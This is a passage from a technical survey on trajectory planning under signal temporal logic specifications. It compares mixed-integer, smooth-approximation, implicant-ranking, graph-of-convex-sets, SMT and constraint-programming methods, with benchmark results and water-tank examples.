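(p or not q or r) and (not p or q or r)

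true. To turn it into a planning problem, take a point that can be anywhere between −1 and 1 at each step, regardless of where it was before. Its position at steps 1, 2 and 3 represents p, q and r. A position of at least 0.5 means "true", and one of at most −0.5 means "false". The formula becomes the rule

(x(1) ≥ 0.5 or x(2) ≤ −0.5 or x(3) ≥ 0.5) and (x(1) ≤ −0.5 or x(2) ≥ 0.5 or x(3) ≥ 0.5).

If some choice of truth values makes the formula true, the matching trajectory of 1s and −1s obeys the rule. Conversely, any trajectory that obeys the rule gives such a choice if we set each variable to true where the position is at least 0.5 and false elsewhere. A fast method for all STL planning problems would therefore also solve all satisfiability problems quickly. The construction needs no obstacles, inertia or nested operators, so simplifying the dynamics does not make the problem easy in general.

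The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of choices. In a test by Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, each robot must use one of three charging stations at one of 7 steps, then reach one of several goals within 12 steps. With three robots and three goals, each robot has 756 options, which gives 432 million combinations. With eight robots and eight goals, each robot has 2,016 options, which gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶ combinations.

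### Where mixed-integer programs become impractical

In *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025) timed an earlier mixed-integer formulation on the four robot tasks from Kurtz and Lin's benchmark. They ran Gurobi on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-13700H processor and a 600-second time limit. At 25 steps, Gurobi solved every task in less than 4 seconds. At 50 steps, it took 82 seconds on the narrow-passage task and 470 seconds on the two-target task, and ran out of time on the other two. At 75 steps, it ran out of time on all four. Kurtz and Lin's logarithmic encoding had solved all four at 50 steps, but with a longer time limit.

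Accounting for disturbances reduces the size of the program that can be solved in time. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) required a robot's plan to work for every disturbance within a known range. Gurobi took 41 seconds to compute the first plan over 25 steps on a laptop with an i7-10510U processor, but the controller had only half a second.

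Nonlinear dynamics also reduce the size of problem a solver can handle. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues ran the solver SCIP on the charging task for wheeled robots, with 20 steps and ten random seeds for each number of robots. They limited each run to 10,000 seconds but do not say which computer they used. SCIP found a plan in every run with three or four robots, in nine runs with five, in three with six, and in one with eight.

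### Splitting the horizon

One way to shrink the program is to cut the time axis into pieces and plan one piece at a time. If 40 binary variables split into four independent groups of 10, the worst case drops from about a trillion combinations to about four thousand.

Yu and colleagues use the example

G[0,100] A ∧ F[21,50] B ∧ F[81,100] C.

An "always" requirement can be split at any time step, and the two "eventually" windows do not overlap, so this rule splits into four pieces of at most 30 steps each.

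As with Smith and colleagues' controller, a plan for one piece can make the next piece impossible. Suppose the tank must reach 2 metres at some step from 0 to 3 and be down to 1 metre at step 4. A program that covers only steps 0 to 3 may fill the tank to 3 metres, and the pump cannot remove 2 metres in one step. Yu and colleagues therefore require each piece to end in a **terminal set**, the set of states from which the rest of the rule can still be satisfied. For the tank, these are the levels up to 2 metres. Yu and colleagues calculate the sets before the controller starts, working backwards from the end of the rule, and prove that if the first program has a solution, so do all later ones.

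With exact terminal sets, the method finds a plan whenever the full program does. In practice, Yu and colleagues use smaller sets that are easier to calculate, so the method is still sound but may miss some plans. In their test, a robot with four state variables had to visit three regions in turn. Splitting the 25 steps into two pieces reduced the time for the first plan from 41 seconds to 0.2, and for the whole run from 83 seconds to 1.4. These times exclude calculating the terminal set, which gets harder with more state variables. The objective, which was almost entirely robustness, got 1.4 percent worse.

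The method does not cover nested temporal operators. It also does not help with an "eventually" that spans the whole horizon, because someone would have to decide in advance which piece should satisfy it.

### Smooth approximations of robustness

Gradient-based solvers need no binary variables, but they do need smooth replacements for the minima and maxima in the robustness. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin proposed a common one in 2020. For values a₁, …, aₘ and a constant k > 0, it uses

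- for the maximum: (a₁·exp(k·a₁) + … + aₘ·exp(k·aₘ)) / (exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·aₘ))
- for the minimum: −(1/k)·log(exp(−k·a₁) + … + exp(−k·aₘ))

The first formula is a weighted average in which larger values count for more. With tank levels of 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, the true maximum of x − 2 is 0.5. The formula gives 0.31 for k = 2 and 0.497 for k = 10. Neither formula exceeds the true value, so if a rule contains no negations, any trajectory with a positive score is guaranteed to obey it. Some other approximations overestimate the maximum, so they can accept a trajectory that breaks the rule.

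Underestimating can also make the program reject valid plans. The cheapest tank plan, with levels 0, 1, 2 and 2, only just reaches 2 metres, so the true maximum is 0. The approximation is slightly negative for every k, so a program that requires a score of at least 0 would reject this plan. Han and colleagues prove that such errors are unavoidable in general. For example, if a robot keeps the same distance from a wall at 26 time points, the approximate minimum is too low by log(26)/k, which is 13 centimetres for k = 25. A larger k reduces the error but makes the exponentials grow so fast that they cause numerical problems.

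This approach allows nonlinear dynamics and curved regions, but the solver may still stop at a local optimum that breaks the rule.

### Exact reformulations with continuous weights

Han and colleagues avoid the approximation error with the continuous weights that Bahari Kordabad and colleagues later examined. For the tank's "eventually", the constraint is

λ₀·(x(0) − 2) + λ₁·(x(1) − 2) + λ₂·(x(2) − 2) + λ₃·(x(3) − 2) ≥ 0,

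where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one level must be 2 or more. Conversely, if one level is high enough, putting all the weight on it satisfies the constraint. The program therefore allows exactly the same trajectories as the original rule and has the same global optimum, but it is nonconvex.

Han and colleagues compared this method with the smooth approximation on the four benchmark tasks, using the nonlinear solver SNOPT for both. Each run started from the 25-step mixed-integer solution, stretched to the new horizon. The table gives solve times in seconds, with the objective value in brackets; lower values are better.

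| Task | Steps | Mixed-integer | Exact weights | Smooth approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | 50 | 470 (1.67) | 5.1 (1.68) | 5.2 (1.70) |
| Two targets | 75 | over 600 | 11.6 (0.96) | 10.4 (0.98) |
| Five groups | 50 | over 600 | 9.8 (3.32) | 8.1 (3.37) |
| Five groups | 75 | over 600 | 35.6 (2.18) | 21.5 (2.22) |
| Narrow passages | 50 | 82 (0.88) | 8.7 (0.88) | 2.7 (0.92) |
| Narrow passages | 75 | over 600 | 32.9 (0.53) | 8.1 (0.58) |
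| Keys and doors | 50 | over 600 | 569 (12.58) | 9.6 (14.00) |
| Keys and doors | 75 | over 600 | over 600 | 47.5 (8.86) |

The exact method found a better plan every time it finished, but the smooth approximation was usually faster. Both benefited from a starting plan in which Gurobi had already made the right choices. This suggests using a short mixed-integer program to make the choices and a nonlinear solver to refine the plan over a longer horizon.

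A good starting plan is harder to find for nonlinear systems. When Han and colleagues started from 100 random guesses for a wheeled robot, the exact method failed 19 times and the smooth approximation 14 times. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also uses an exact smooth reformulation, for nonlinear systems with random disturbances.

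In the one-dimensional example of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, with a reachable goal around −1 and an unreachable one around 2, the exact method can get stuck on the wrong goal. They show that three obvious remedies can fail as well:

- The solver could start with a looser constraint and tighten it gradually. This can lead it to 0.5, where both goals look equally good, and a small step to the right then favours the wrong one.
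- It could alternate between choosing the best weights and choosing the best position. From any start above 0.5, it picks the unreachable goal in every round.
- It could start with all the weight on the reachable goal. If the point starts at 0.9, the other goal still scores higher, so the solver may move the weight back.

### Ranked implicants

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues instead fix the choices before they call the nonlinear solver. An **implicant** is a set of conditions, each a predicate at a particular step, that together are enough to make the rule true. Their earlier example, in which A must hold within 2 steps from both step 0 and step 1, has three. Writing A₀ for "A holds at step 0" and so on, the rule unrolls to

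(A₀ or A₁ or A₂) and (A₁ or A₂ or A₃).

Each of the nine selections contains one condition from each bracket. Picking A₁ from both brackets gives the implicant {A₁}, which makes every larger set containing A₁ redundant, and the same goes for {A₂}. The only selection with neither A₁ nor A₂ is {A₀, A₃}, which is the remaining implicant. A trajectory satisfies the rule exactly when it meets every condition in at least one implicant.

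The method first uses a smooth approximation to calculate a reference trajectory, which may violate the rule. It scores each implicant by its worst condition along that trajectory and tries the implicants from the highest score down. For each one, a nonlinear solver looks for a plan that satisfies its conditions. The program it solves contains no "or" and no weights. In the one-dimensional example, a reference position of 0.7 puts the unreachable goal first. The solver finds no plan for it, then tries the other goal and finds the optimum near −0.5. A poor ranking slows the search but never removes an implicant. The search is therefore complete if the nonlinear solver finds a plan for every implicant that has one, which local solvers do not guarantee.

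On the charging task, SCIP stopped at its first valid plan, and its times are averages over the successful runs only.

| Robots | Ranked implicants, seconds | SCIP, successful runs | SCIP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 10 of 10 | 132 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 10 of 10 | 563 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 9 of 10 | 1,301 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 3 of 10 | 2,098 |
| 7 | 75.8 | 2 of 10 | 6,492 |
| 8 | 134.5 | 1 of 10 | 5,046 |

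Bahari Kordabad and colleagues also created ten variants by slightly moving the starts and goals of the eight robots. In five of them, the top-ranked implicant had no solution, but the search never needed more than six attempts or 223 seconds. The search is fast partly because the software uses knowledge of the task. It skips goals that are too far away and leaves plans in which two robots share a goal until last.

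The method works well when many implicants have a plan and the ranking puts one of them near the top. If no plan exists, the search has to go through the entire list, which for eight robots could contain up to 2.7 × 10²⁶ implicants before any are skipped. The method is therefore rarely a practical way to show that no plan exists.

### Graphs of convex sets

The methods above divide time into steps, so a longer horizon means a larger program. *STL-GCS* (De Carli, Marchesini and Dimarogonas, 2026) treats time as a coordinate, like position. For each task, it constructs a funnel, a region that contains the starting position and shrinks until it lies inside the target at the required time. Any trajectory that stays in the funnel therefore reaches the target on time. For example, if the tank must hold 2 metres at step 3, the smallest funnel that includes the empty tank requires x(t) ≥ 2t/3.

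With linear predicates, the funnel and the target are convex sets in time and space. The software combines them with a map of obstacle-free convex regions to form a graph, and each path through the graph completes the tasks in an allowed order. As in Kurtz and Lin's version for LTL, a convex relaxation followed by rounding then selects a path and a smooth curve along it. The curve stays inside the sets even between samples. The size of the graph depends on the number of tasks and regions, not on the length of the horizon.

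In one experiment, the rule required a robot that floats over a flat floor to complete one of four missions, each with four timed tasks spread over about two minutes. Planning took 34 seconds, more than half of it spent building the graph. Planning took 58 seconds for a simulated quadrotor with similar missions. De Carli and colleagues did not test a mixed-integer program on the same missions, so these times do not show whether their method is faster.

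The main loss is completeness, because a plan can obey the rule but leave the funnel, as the tank plan with levels 0, 0, 1, 2 does at step 1. The rule must also be an "or" of alternatives, each of which is an "and" of simple tasks with at most two nested temporal operators. Rewriting a rule in this form can produce exponentially many alternatives. The planner also uses a simple model in which it directly controls the acceleration or a higher derivative of the position, so a feedback controller has to keep the real, nonlinear robot inside the planned sets. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* builds its graph from an automaton with clocks rather than from funnels.

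### Relaxing the rule

Sometimes the program has no solution because the rule is too strict. Sadraddini and Belta's controller then relaxes the predicates, so that the tank may stop slightly short of 2 metres. This makes no sense for some tasks, such as picking up an object from a fixed shelf, where arriving late is better than stopping nearby. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) therefore relaxes the time windows, lengthening the window for an "eventually" and shortening it for an "always".

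The relaxation of a task is the change made to it, as a fraction of the largest change the user allows. Suppose the tank must reach 2 metres at step 0 or 1, but the pump can manage this only at step 2. If the user allows a change of up to two steps, the length of the window, this one-step delay is a relaxation of 1/2. A task that needs a larger change than allowed is given a relaxation of 1 and dropped from the plan. The program minimises the average relaxation over all tasks and is still a mixed-integer linear program if the dynamics and predicates are linear.

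Averaging distinguishes plans that have the same temporal robustness. In one example, a signal should stay above a limit for 46 steps. One trajectory violates this requirement in the last 9 steps, and another violates it in both the first 9 and the last 9. Both trajectories have the same temporal robustness because it depends only on the worst violation, whereas Buyukkocak and Aksaray's averaged measure gives 9/46 and 18/46.

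Optimising an average can also sacrifice an important task to keep several minor ones on time. If "always avoid the obstacle" is one of the tasks, the solver may shorten it, so safety rules should remain fixed constraints. Another option is to rank the rules, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). In a lexicographic order, a lower-ranked rule matters only when plans are equally good on all the higher-ranked ones. A planner can enforce this by solving one program per rank, first minimising the violation of the top rule, then fixing that violation as a limit and minimising the violation of the next. Suppose the rules for the tank, from most to least important, are to never overflow, to reach 2 metres by step 1, and to use at most 1.5 metres of pumping. The minimum violation is zero overflow in the first program, a delay of one step in the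 second, and half a metre of extra pumping in the third.

Relaxing the specification makes a search that stops early much more likely to have a plan to return, because every trajectory that the system can follow becomes a valid solution with some amount of violation. Relaxation does not make the program smaller.

### What each method gives up

The table compares the methods, assuming exact arithmetic and a correct model.

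| Method | Sound | Complete | Optimal | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixed-integer program | Yes | Yes | Globally | Linear or piecewise linear; nonlinear with solvers such as SCIP, but slowly |
| Splitting the horizon | Yes | Only with exact terminal sets | Within each piece | Nonlinear in theory, linear in the test |
| Smooth approximation | Only if it never overestimates robustness | No | Locally, for the approximate score | Smooth nonlinear |
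| Exact continuous weights | Yes | No | Locally | Smooth nonlinear |
| Ranked implicants | Yes | Only if the nonlinear solver never misses a plan | Locally, for the first implicant that works | Smooth nonlinear |
| Graphs of convex sets (STL-GCS) | Yes | No | Approximately | Simple linear model for planning, nonlinear for the controller |
| Relaxed time windows | For the relaxed rule | Yes, for the relaxed rule | Smallest average relaxation | Linear |
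| Ranked rules, one mixed-integer program per rank | For the rules with no remaining violation | Yes, for the relaxed rules | Smallest violation in order of rank | Linear or piecewise linear |

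## Do SMT or constraint-programming solvers do better?

Mixed-integer solvers handle a temporal rule through the linear relaxation of its encoding, while two other kinds of solver work on the logic more directly. A **satisfiability modulo theories (SMT)** solver combines a solver for true-or-false formulas (a SAT solver) with one for arithmetic. A **constraint programming (CP)** solver keeps a range of possible values for each variable and deletes those that the constraints exclude. Both can express "or" without big-M constraints.

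### One rule in three solvers

Suppose the tank starts empty and the pump can add or remove at most 1 metre per step, as before. The level must be at least 2 metres at step 2 or step 4, and the tank must be empty at step 3 or step 5. Three of the four combinations require a change of at least 2 metres in a single step, so the only feasible one is to reach 2 metres at step 2 and be empty at step 5. The plan with the least pumping adds 2 metres and removes 2 metres, for a total of 4.

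A MILP solver gets four binary variables, one for each condition. In the first relaxation, all four can be 1/2. A level of 1 metre from step 1 onwards satisfies this relaxation and costs only 1. If the solver then fixes "high at step 4" to 1, the relaxation still has a solution, in which the tank counts as two-thirds empty at step 3 and one-third empty at step 5. The solver has to branch again to discover that this combination is impossible. It solves seven relaxations in all, and ends with a guarantee that no plan costs less than 4. (Real solvers also narrow the variables' ranges at each branch, which would shorten this search.)

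An SMT solver starts with the logic alone, which is (H2 or H4) and (E3 or E5), where H2 means "high at step 2" and E3 means "empty at step 3". Suppose the SAT solver proposes H4 and E5. The arithmetic solver finds that the pump is too weak for this and returns the reason, which the SAT solver adds as the clause "not H4 or not E5". The next proposal, H4 and E3, also fails and adds "not H4 or not E3". Since E3 or E5 must be true, the two clauses together rule out H4. H2 and E3 fails next, which leaves only H2 and E5, and the arithmetic solver finds a plan for that combination. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) calls this approach lazy, because the arithmetic solver checks only the combinations that the SAT solver proposes.

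Learned clauses are more useful in larger problems. If the rule also had 20 either-or choices about other tanks, the clause "not H4 or not E5" would eliminate about a million combinations at once. A basic branch-and-bound search could run into the same conflict in many different branches.

A CP solver works with ranges of values. Measured in whole metres, the level at step 2 is 0, 1 or 2, and the level at step 4 is anything from 0 to 3. Suppose the solver guesses that the level at step 4 is at least 2. The pump's limit then keeps the levels at steps 3 and 5 at 1 or more, so the tank is empty at neither step, and the guess is wrong. Ruling out this one guess settles all four conditions, because the level at step 4 is then at most 1, so the level at step 2 must be 2, the level at step 3 is at least 1, and the tank must be empty at step 5.

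Modern CP solvers also learn from such failures. *Global Difference Constraint Propagation for Constraint Programming* (Kletzander, Dekker and colleagues, 2026) describes **lazy clause generation**, in which the solver records an explanation for every deletion, such as "the level at step 3 is at least 1 because the level at step 4 is at least 2". After a failure, it combines the explanations into a new constraint, here "the level at step 4 is never 2 or more". The two kinds of solver are therefore no longer clearly distinct. For instance, Google's CP-SAT combines SAT-based reasoning, propagation of integer ranges and linear relaxations, according to the *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026).

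### What should favour each solver

The SMT search above found a valid plan, but not necessarily the best one. **Optimisation modulo theories (OMT)** extends SMT with an objective to minimise. In the simplest method, the solver finds a plan with an objective value of, say, 6, adds the constraint that the value must be less than 6, and searches again, repeating this until no better plan exists. A user who stops this search early does not know how much better the best plan might be, whereas branch-and-bound always has a lower bound on the best value. MILP should therefore do well when the objective adds up many small terms, such as the energy a building uses in each hour.

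SMT should do well when a problem has many choices but each conflict involves only a few of them, because every learned clause is then short and excludes many combinations. For the same reason, it should be good at proving that no plan exists. This can be hard for a MILP solver because the relaxation often has a fractional solution even when the real problem has none. MILP is better suited to problems with many continuous variables, which linear programming handles efficiently. CP should suit problems that consist mainly of timing and shared resources, where removing impossible values from the variables' ranges resolves most of the choices.

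### Teams of robots on a graph

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tests SMT on STL planning. In it, Smith and Leahy generated random graphs on which robots travel between places, where each edge takes a whole number of steps to cross. They also generated random tasks in a fragment of STL that has "always", "eventually", "and" and "or", but no "until" or negation. One example requires a robot with an infrared sensor to spend 2 steps in a green region within the first 5 steps, and a robot with a camera to spend 3 steps in a blue region every 10 steps, for 100 steps.

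The solvers had to maximise robustness, which here means the number of robots beyond those required in the region with the fewest extra robots. The SMT version defines a maximum as a number that is at least as large as every value and equal to one of them. The second condition is a plain "or", so it needs no selectors and no M. For each robot and step, an integer records the robot's location, or −1 if it is travelling. Under the motion rule, a robot at place n next spends the necessary number of steps travelling to some place m, and then it is at m. The program includes only the places mentioned in the tasks and each robot's starting point.

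Smith and Leahy gave these programs to Z3, an open-source SMT solver, and gave Gurobi and SCIP an earlier MILP formulation of the same problems. The table shows how the 720 runs with each solver ended.

| Solver | Finished | Found a plan | Proved that none exists | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 695 | 154 | 541 | 25 |
| Z3 | 679 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| SCIP | 471 | 102 | 369 | 249 |

Z3 was 2 to 25 times as fast as SCIP but generally slower than Gurobi. Compared with both MILP solvers, Z3 did better as the horizon got longer and worse as the number of robots increased.

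Three quarters of the problems had no solution, which probably helped Z3. It matched Gurobi on these problems, and its 16 extra timeouts correspond exactly to the 16 extra plans Gurobi found. The objective may also have helped. Robustness is a whole number of robots, so an OMT solver can improve it only a few times before reaching the maximum, whereas an objective such as the amount of water pumped could improve in tiny steps.

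Smith and Leahy attribute the effect of the horizon to the number of binary variables, which grows with the horizon in MILP but not in SMT. This explanation is incomplete, since their SMT program also has a position variable for every robot at every step. Their explanation for the effect of team size is more convincing. The MILP formulation only counts how many robots of each type are in each place, so planning for ten identical robots is hardly more difficult than planning for two. The SMT formulation tracks each robot separately, so swapping two identical robots produces a different plan that the solver may have to consider.

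The experiment therefore compares solvers that use different formulations, and it can't show how much of the difference in performance comes from the solver. Running Gurobi with individual positions, or Z3 with counts, would help separate the two effects. All runs used one laptop and only graph models. Smith and Leahy leave other dynamics to future work. They point out that SMT needs a specially designed encoding for each type of system, while MILP formulations usually cover a more general class.

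### Planning again after a change

When a problem changes slightly, an SMT solver can keep many of its learned clauses. If the pump in the tank example loses half its power, the change only removes options, so every impossible combination stays impossible and all the learned clauses remain valid. If the pump gets stronger, the solver has to drop the clauses that depended on the old limit. A MILP solver can reuse its old plan as a first incumbent if the plan is still valid, but it usually has to rebuild most of its bounds.

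To test this, Smith and Leahy removed an edge that the first plan used and ran the solvers again. In most cases, Z3 needed less than half its original time, a clearly better ratio than Gurobi's or SCIP's. Some of the MILP runs took so much longer the second time that Smith and Leahy left them off the graph. However, they report each solver's second time only as a fraction of its first, and a robot that has to react quickly needs a plan that takes few seconds to compute. If Gurobi finds the first plan in 1 second and Z3 in 4, Z3 still needs 2 seconds at half its original time, while Gurobi can start from scratch and finish in about 1.

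The same advantage helps in the search for a lasso, where the user increases the plan's length until the solver succeeds. *Automatic Trajectory Synthesis for Real-Time Temporal Logic* (2020) adds constraints only once if they do not depend on the length. At each new length, it replaces only the constraints that depend on it, such as the loop constraint, and the solver keeps the clauses it learned in earlier rounds. The paper reports that this makes the search drastically faster.

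### SAT solving with convex optimisation

Z3's arithmetic is weak when a robot has many continuous variables. *SMC* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces it with a convex optimisation solver, an approach called **satisfiability modulo convex programming**. The SAT solver proposes a combination of conditions, such as a sequence of cells for a quadrotor to fly through, and the convex solver checks whether the dynamics allow it. The convex solver handles only the constraints that the proposal switches on, so its problem is usually much smaller than a relaxation of the whole problem.

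The method works if no convex constraint is negated, because the negation of a convex constraint is generally not convex. This condition does not restrict negation-free STL with linear predicates.

Short explanations are essential because if the convex solver returned only that a sequence of 30 cells is impossible, the SAT solver could change just the last cell and try again. Shoukry and colleagues look for the shortest impossible beginning. If the quadrotor cannot get through the first five cells in time, the new clause excludes every sequence that starts with those five. They prove that solving a single convex program is enough to find this beginning. A more general method finds the smallest conflicting set of constraints anywhere in the sequence, but it takes longer, and in their tests the extra time was often not worthwhile.

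Shoukry and colleagues compared their solver, SatEx, with CPLEX and Z3 on artificial problems with 100 continuous variables. CPLEX was faster than SatEx up to about 15,000 logical constraints, after which SatEx was faster, eventually by four to five orders of magnitude. This test strongly favours SatEx because the problems were built so that the SAT solver's first proposal would always work, and logic and arithmetic hardly interact. When they instead fixed the number of logical constraints at 7,000 and increased the number of continuous variables, SatEx was about twice as fast as CPLEX at first but gradually lost its lead. Z3 exceeded the 600-second time limit on problems with more than 1,500 continuous variables.

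The motion-planning tests are more informative. A quadrotor with 14 state variables had to avoid random obstacles while flying through a space 4 metres wide, 4 metres high and up to 15 metres long. SatEx was faster than CPLEX, and its lead increased with the length of the space. Z3 did not finish any of these problems within 15 minutes. For a robot moving in a plane, SatEx took 3 seconds with 4 state variables and 76 seconds with 20. Two sampling-based planners, which grow a tree of random motions, took more than an hour with 8 state variables.

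Shoukry and colleagues also planned for teams of robots. In one task, the robots only had to reach their goals without colliding. In the other, an LTL rule required all of them to meet repeatedly in one region and to split up repeatedly between two others, occupying both at the same moment. The table gives the times for robots with 4 state variables each.

| Robots | Reach the goals, seconds | Meet and split up forever, seconds |
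|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 106 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 444 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1,335 |
| 6 | 26 | over 1,800 |
| 8 | 1,230 | over 1,800 |

They did not report MILP solver times for these team tasks, so the table shows only how quickly the difficulty grows. SatEx also stops at the first valid plan, so an engineer who wants to save energy would need an extra optimisation step. The comparisons with CPLEX do not show how long that step would take.

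### When MILP beats SMT on STL

Sato, An and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications*, found a different ranking. They generated trajectories that satisfy a formula to check whether it means what its author intended. Their examples include seven hazardous situations from ISO 34502, a safety standard for automated driving, with simple models of two cars and very complicated formulas. When they left out a basic condition on the cars' motion, the solver produced a trajectory in which one car jumped instantly past the other, which showed that the condition was necessary.

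Sato and colleagues' MILP encoding divides time into a small number of intervals, N, and the solver chooses where each interval begins and ends. Every part of the formula must have a fixed truth value throughout each interval. "The rear car comes within 10 metres of the front car during the first 9 seconds and stays there for 1 second" might need three intervals, whereas a fixed step of 0.1 seconds would need about a hundred. Because the encoding covers whole intervals, the formula also holds between samples. The idea came from SMT-based tools. To transfer it to MILP, which has no strict inequalities, they added a small margin, so the solver can miss a trajectory that only just satisfies the formula.

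As with lassos, the user increases N until the solver succeeds. In their tests, the failed attempts took little time. The table compares their tool, STLts, with the SMT tool STLmc and the fixed-step MILP tool BluSTL. Each run had a limit of 600 seconds.

| Problem | STLts, seconds | STLmc, seconds | BluSTL, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end near collision, first formula | 0.1 | over 600 | not supported |
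| Rear-end near collision, second formula | 0.3 | over 600 | 14.3 |
| Rear-end near collision, third formula | 0.1 | over 600 | not supported |
| Robot reaches a goal and stays 3 seconds | 32.5 | 16.5 | not supported |
| Robot leaves one region for another within 3 seconds | 2.1 | 10.0 | not supported |

On the seven ISO formulas, STLts took between 0.2 and 9.9 seconds. Sato and colleagues did not run the other two tools on them.

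The results for the cars are weaker evidence about MILP and SMT than they seem. A car's position depends on its speed multiplied by time, and both are variables, so the exact model is nonlinear. STLts replaces the product with a linear approximation, while STLmc accepts a wider class of models and, according to Sato and colleagues, timed out on everything except linear dynamics. On the two robot problems, where the dynamics are linear, each tool did better once. STLts was almost 50 times as fast as BluSTL, which also uses MILP, though the two were compared on only one problem. For signals that rarely change, choosing the time intervals well may matter more than which solver is used.

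MILP also made it easy to find the most extreme example. For one ISO formula, Sato and colleagues maximized how much faster one car can go than the other by using the speed difference as the objective. The answer settled at about 14.9 after roughly 10 minutes of increasing N. STLmc would have to search for it by solving a series of yes-or-no problems.

### Constraint programming and timing

There seems to be no published comparison of CP and MILP on STL rules. The case for CP rests on its results in scheduling, which has similar either-or rules.

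CP solvers have dedicated building blocks for timing, such as the **interval variable**, which represents an activity by its start, end and length. In IBM's CP Optimizer, an interval variable can also be optional, so the solver decides whether the activity takes place (*A batch production scheduling problem in a reconfigurable hybrid manufacturing-remanufacturing system*, 2025). The task "stay in region A for 4 steps within a window of 8" needs only one interval of length 4, whereas Smith, Ahmad and Leahy's MILP encoding for time window temporal logic has a binary variable for every possible starting step.

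A **global constraint** covers many variables at once. If 20 robots must pass through a door one at a time, a standard MILP formulation uses a binary variable for each of the 190 pairs to record which robot goes first. A CP model uses a single NoOverlap constraint for all 20 intervals. Suppose three robots each need 4 minutes at the door within the same 10-minute window. Any two fit, but all three need 12 minutes. A NoOverlap constraint can detect this conflict immediately, unlike a solver that checks one pair at a time. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) likewise says that global constraints in CP-SAT exclude more values than pairwise "or" conditions do.

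The tank's pump limit, x(t+1) − x(t) ≤ 1 and x(t) − x(t+1) ≤ 1, is a pair of difference constraints, a well-known type of timing constraint with the form x − y ≤ d. CP solvers usually process these constraints one by one, which can miss obvious conclusions. For example, the tank cannot rise by 3 metres between steps 2 and 4, because adding the pump limits for the two steps gives x(4) − x(2) ≤ 2. But the ranges of x(2) and x(4) alone allow levels of 0 and 3, so a CP solver would not detect the contradiction until it had narrowed those ranges further. SMT solvers have long combined difference constraints by treating them as a graph and calculating shortest paths.

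Kletzander and colleagues added a similar method to the CP solver Huub. On 1,080 scheduling problems with up to 1,000 activities that produce and consume resources, the method raised the number Huub solved to optimality from 605 to 660 and cut the number without any answer from 39 to 2. CP-SAT solved 559 to optimality. On 626 varied problems, the method made little difference, and CP-SAT was the strongest solver. The researchers also tested the full SMT-style check, which looks for every condition that follows from each choice, but it usually took more time than it saved.

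There is less evidence comparing CP with MILP. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) cites work by Telha and González-Ramírez in which CP models for warehouse allocation outperformed earlier MILP models and found optimal solutions in fractions of a second. *LASER* (2026), which schedules teams of robots that manufacture timber parts, recommends CP for handling task order, shared equipment and safe distances. Neither application involves continuous dynamics.

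Continuous dynamics are the main obstacle to using CP for STL. CP-SAT accepts only whole numbers, so *Planning and Scheduling Business Processes under Control-Flow Uncertainty* (2026) multiplied all its probabilities by a fixed factor and rounded them. A modeler could similarly round the tank's level to whole millimetres. Rounding changes the model slightly, and large ranges can make propagation slow. For example, the constraints "A is at most B" and "B is at least 2 millimetres below A" contradict each other. If both levels range from 0 to 3,000 millimetres, a solver that processes the constraints separately removes only a few values at a time and needs hundreds of rounds to find the contradiction.

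CP therefore looks most promising for high-level planning, where it would decide which robot does which task and when, while another solver handles the motion. Testing this has become easier because libraries such as CPMpy, described in *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models to CP/SMT/ILP/PB/SAT solvers with CPMpy* (2026), can translate one model for several kinds of solver. The results would still depend partly on the translation, because a solver may propagate a global constraint less effectively if the library has to break it into simpler ones.

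## Which temporal rules do operations research models already contain?

Operations researchers have put rules about time into mixed-integer programs for decades without using temporal logic. In 1962, Garver proposed binary variables that record when a power plant starts, runs and stops (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, 2018). Pnueli brought LTL into systems design fifteen years later. Models for factory schedules and delivery routes contain similar rules. Researchers derived the constraints for each rule by hand, and some give much better bounds than the standard translation of the corresponding temporal-logic formula.

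### Scheduling

Suppose one machine has to do job A, which takes 2 hours, and job B, which takes 3. If s(A) and s(B) are the starting times, the most common rules are

- precedence (B starts after A ends): s(B) ≥ s(A) + 2
- release time (A starts at hour 1 or later): s(A) ≥ 1
- deadline (B ends by hour 8): s(B) + 3 ≤ 8
- no overlap (in either order): s(A) + 2 ≤ s(B) + M·(1 − y) and s(B) + 3 ≤ s(A) + M·y

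Only the no-overlap rule needs a binary variable, y, because it contains an "or". Setting y = 1 puts A first, and y = 0 puts B first.

A **time-indexed** model has a binary variable for every possible starting time instead. For example, x(A,t) is 1 if A starts in hour t, and the x(A,t) add up to 1. Release times and deadlines need no constraints, since the modeler simply leaves out the variables for forbidden starts. Precedence takes one inequality per hour, which lets B start by hour t only if A started by hour t − 2. The no-overlap rule becomes, for every hour t,

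x(A,t−1) + x(A,t) + x(B,t−2) + x(B,t−1) + x(B,t) ≤ 1.

Job A is running in hour t exactly when it started in the last 2 hours, and job B exactly when it started in the last 3, so the sum counts the jobs running in hour t.

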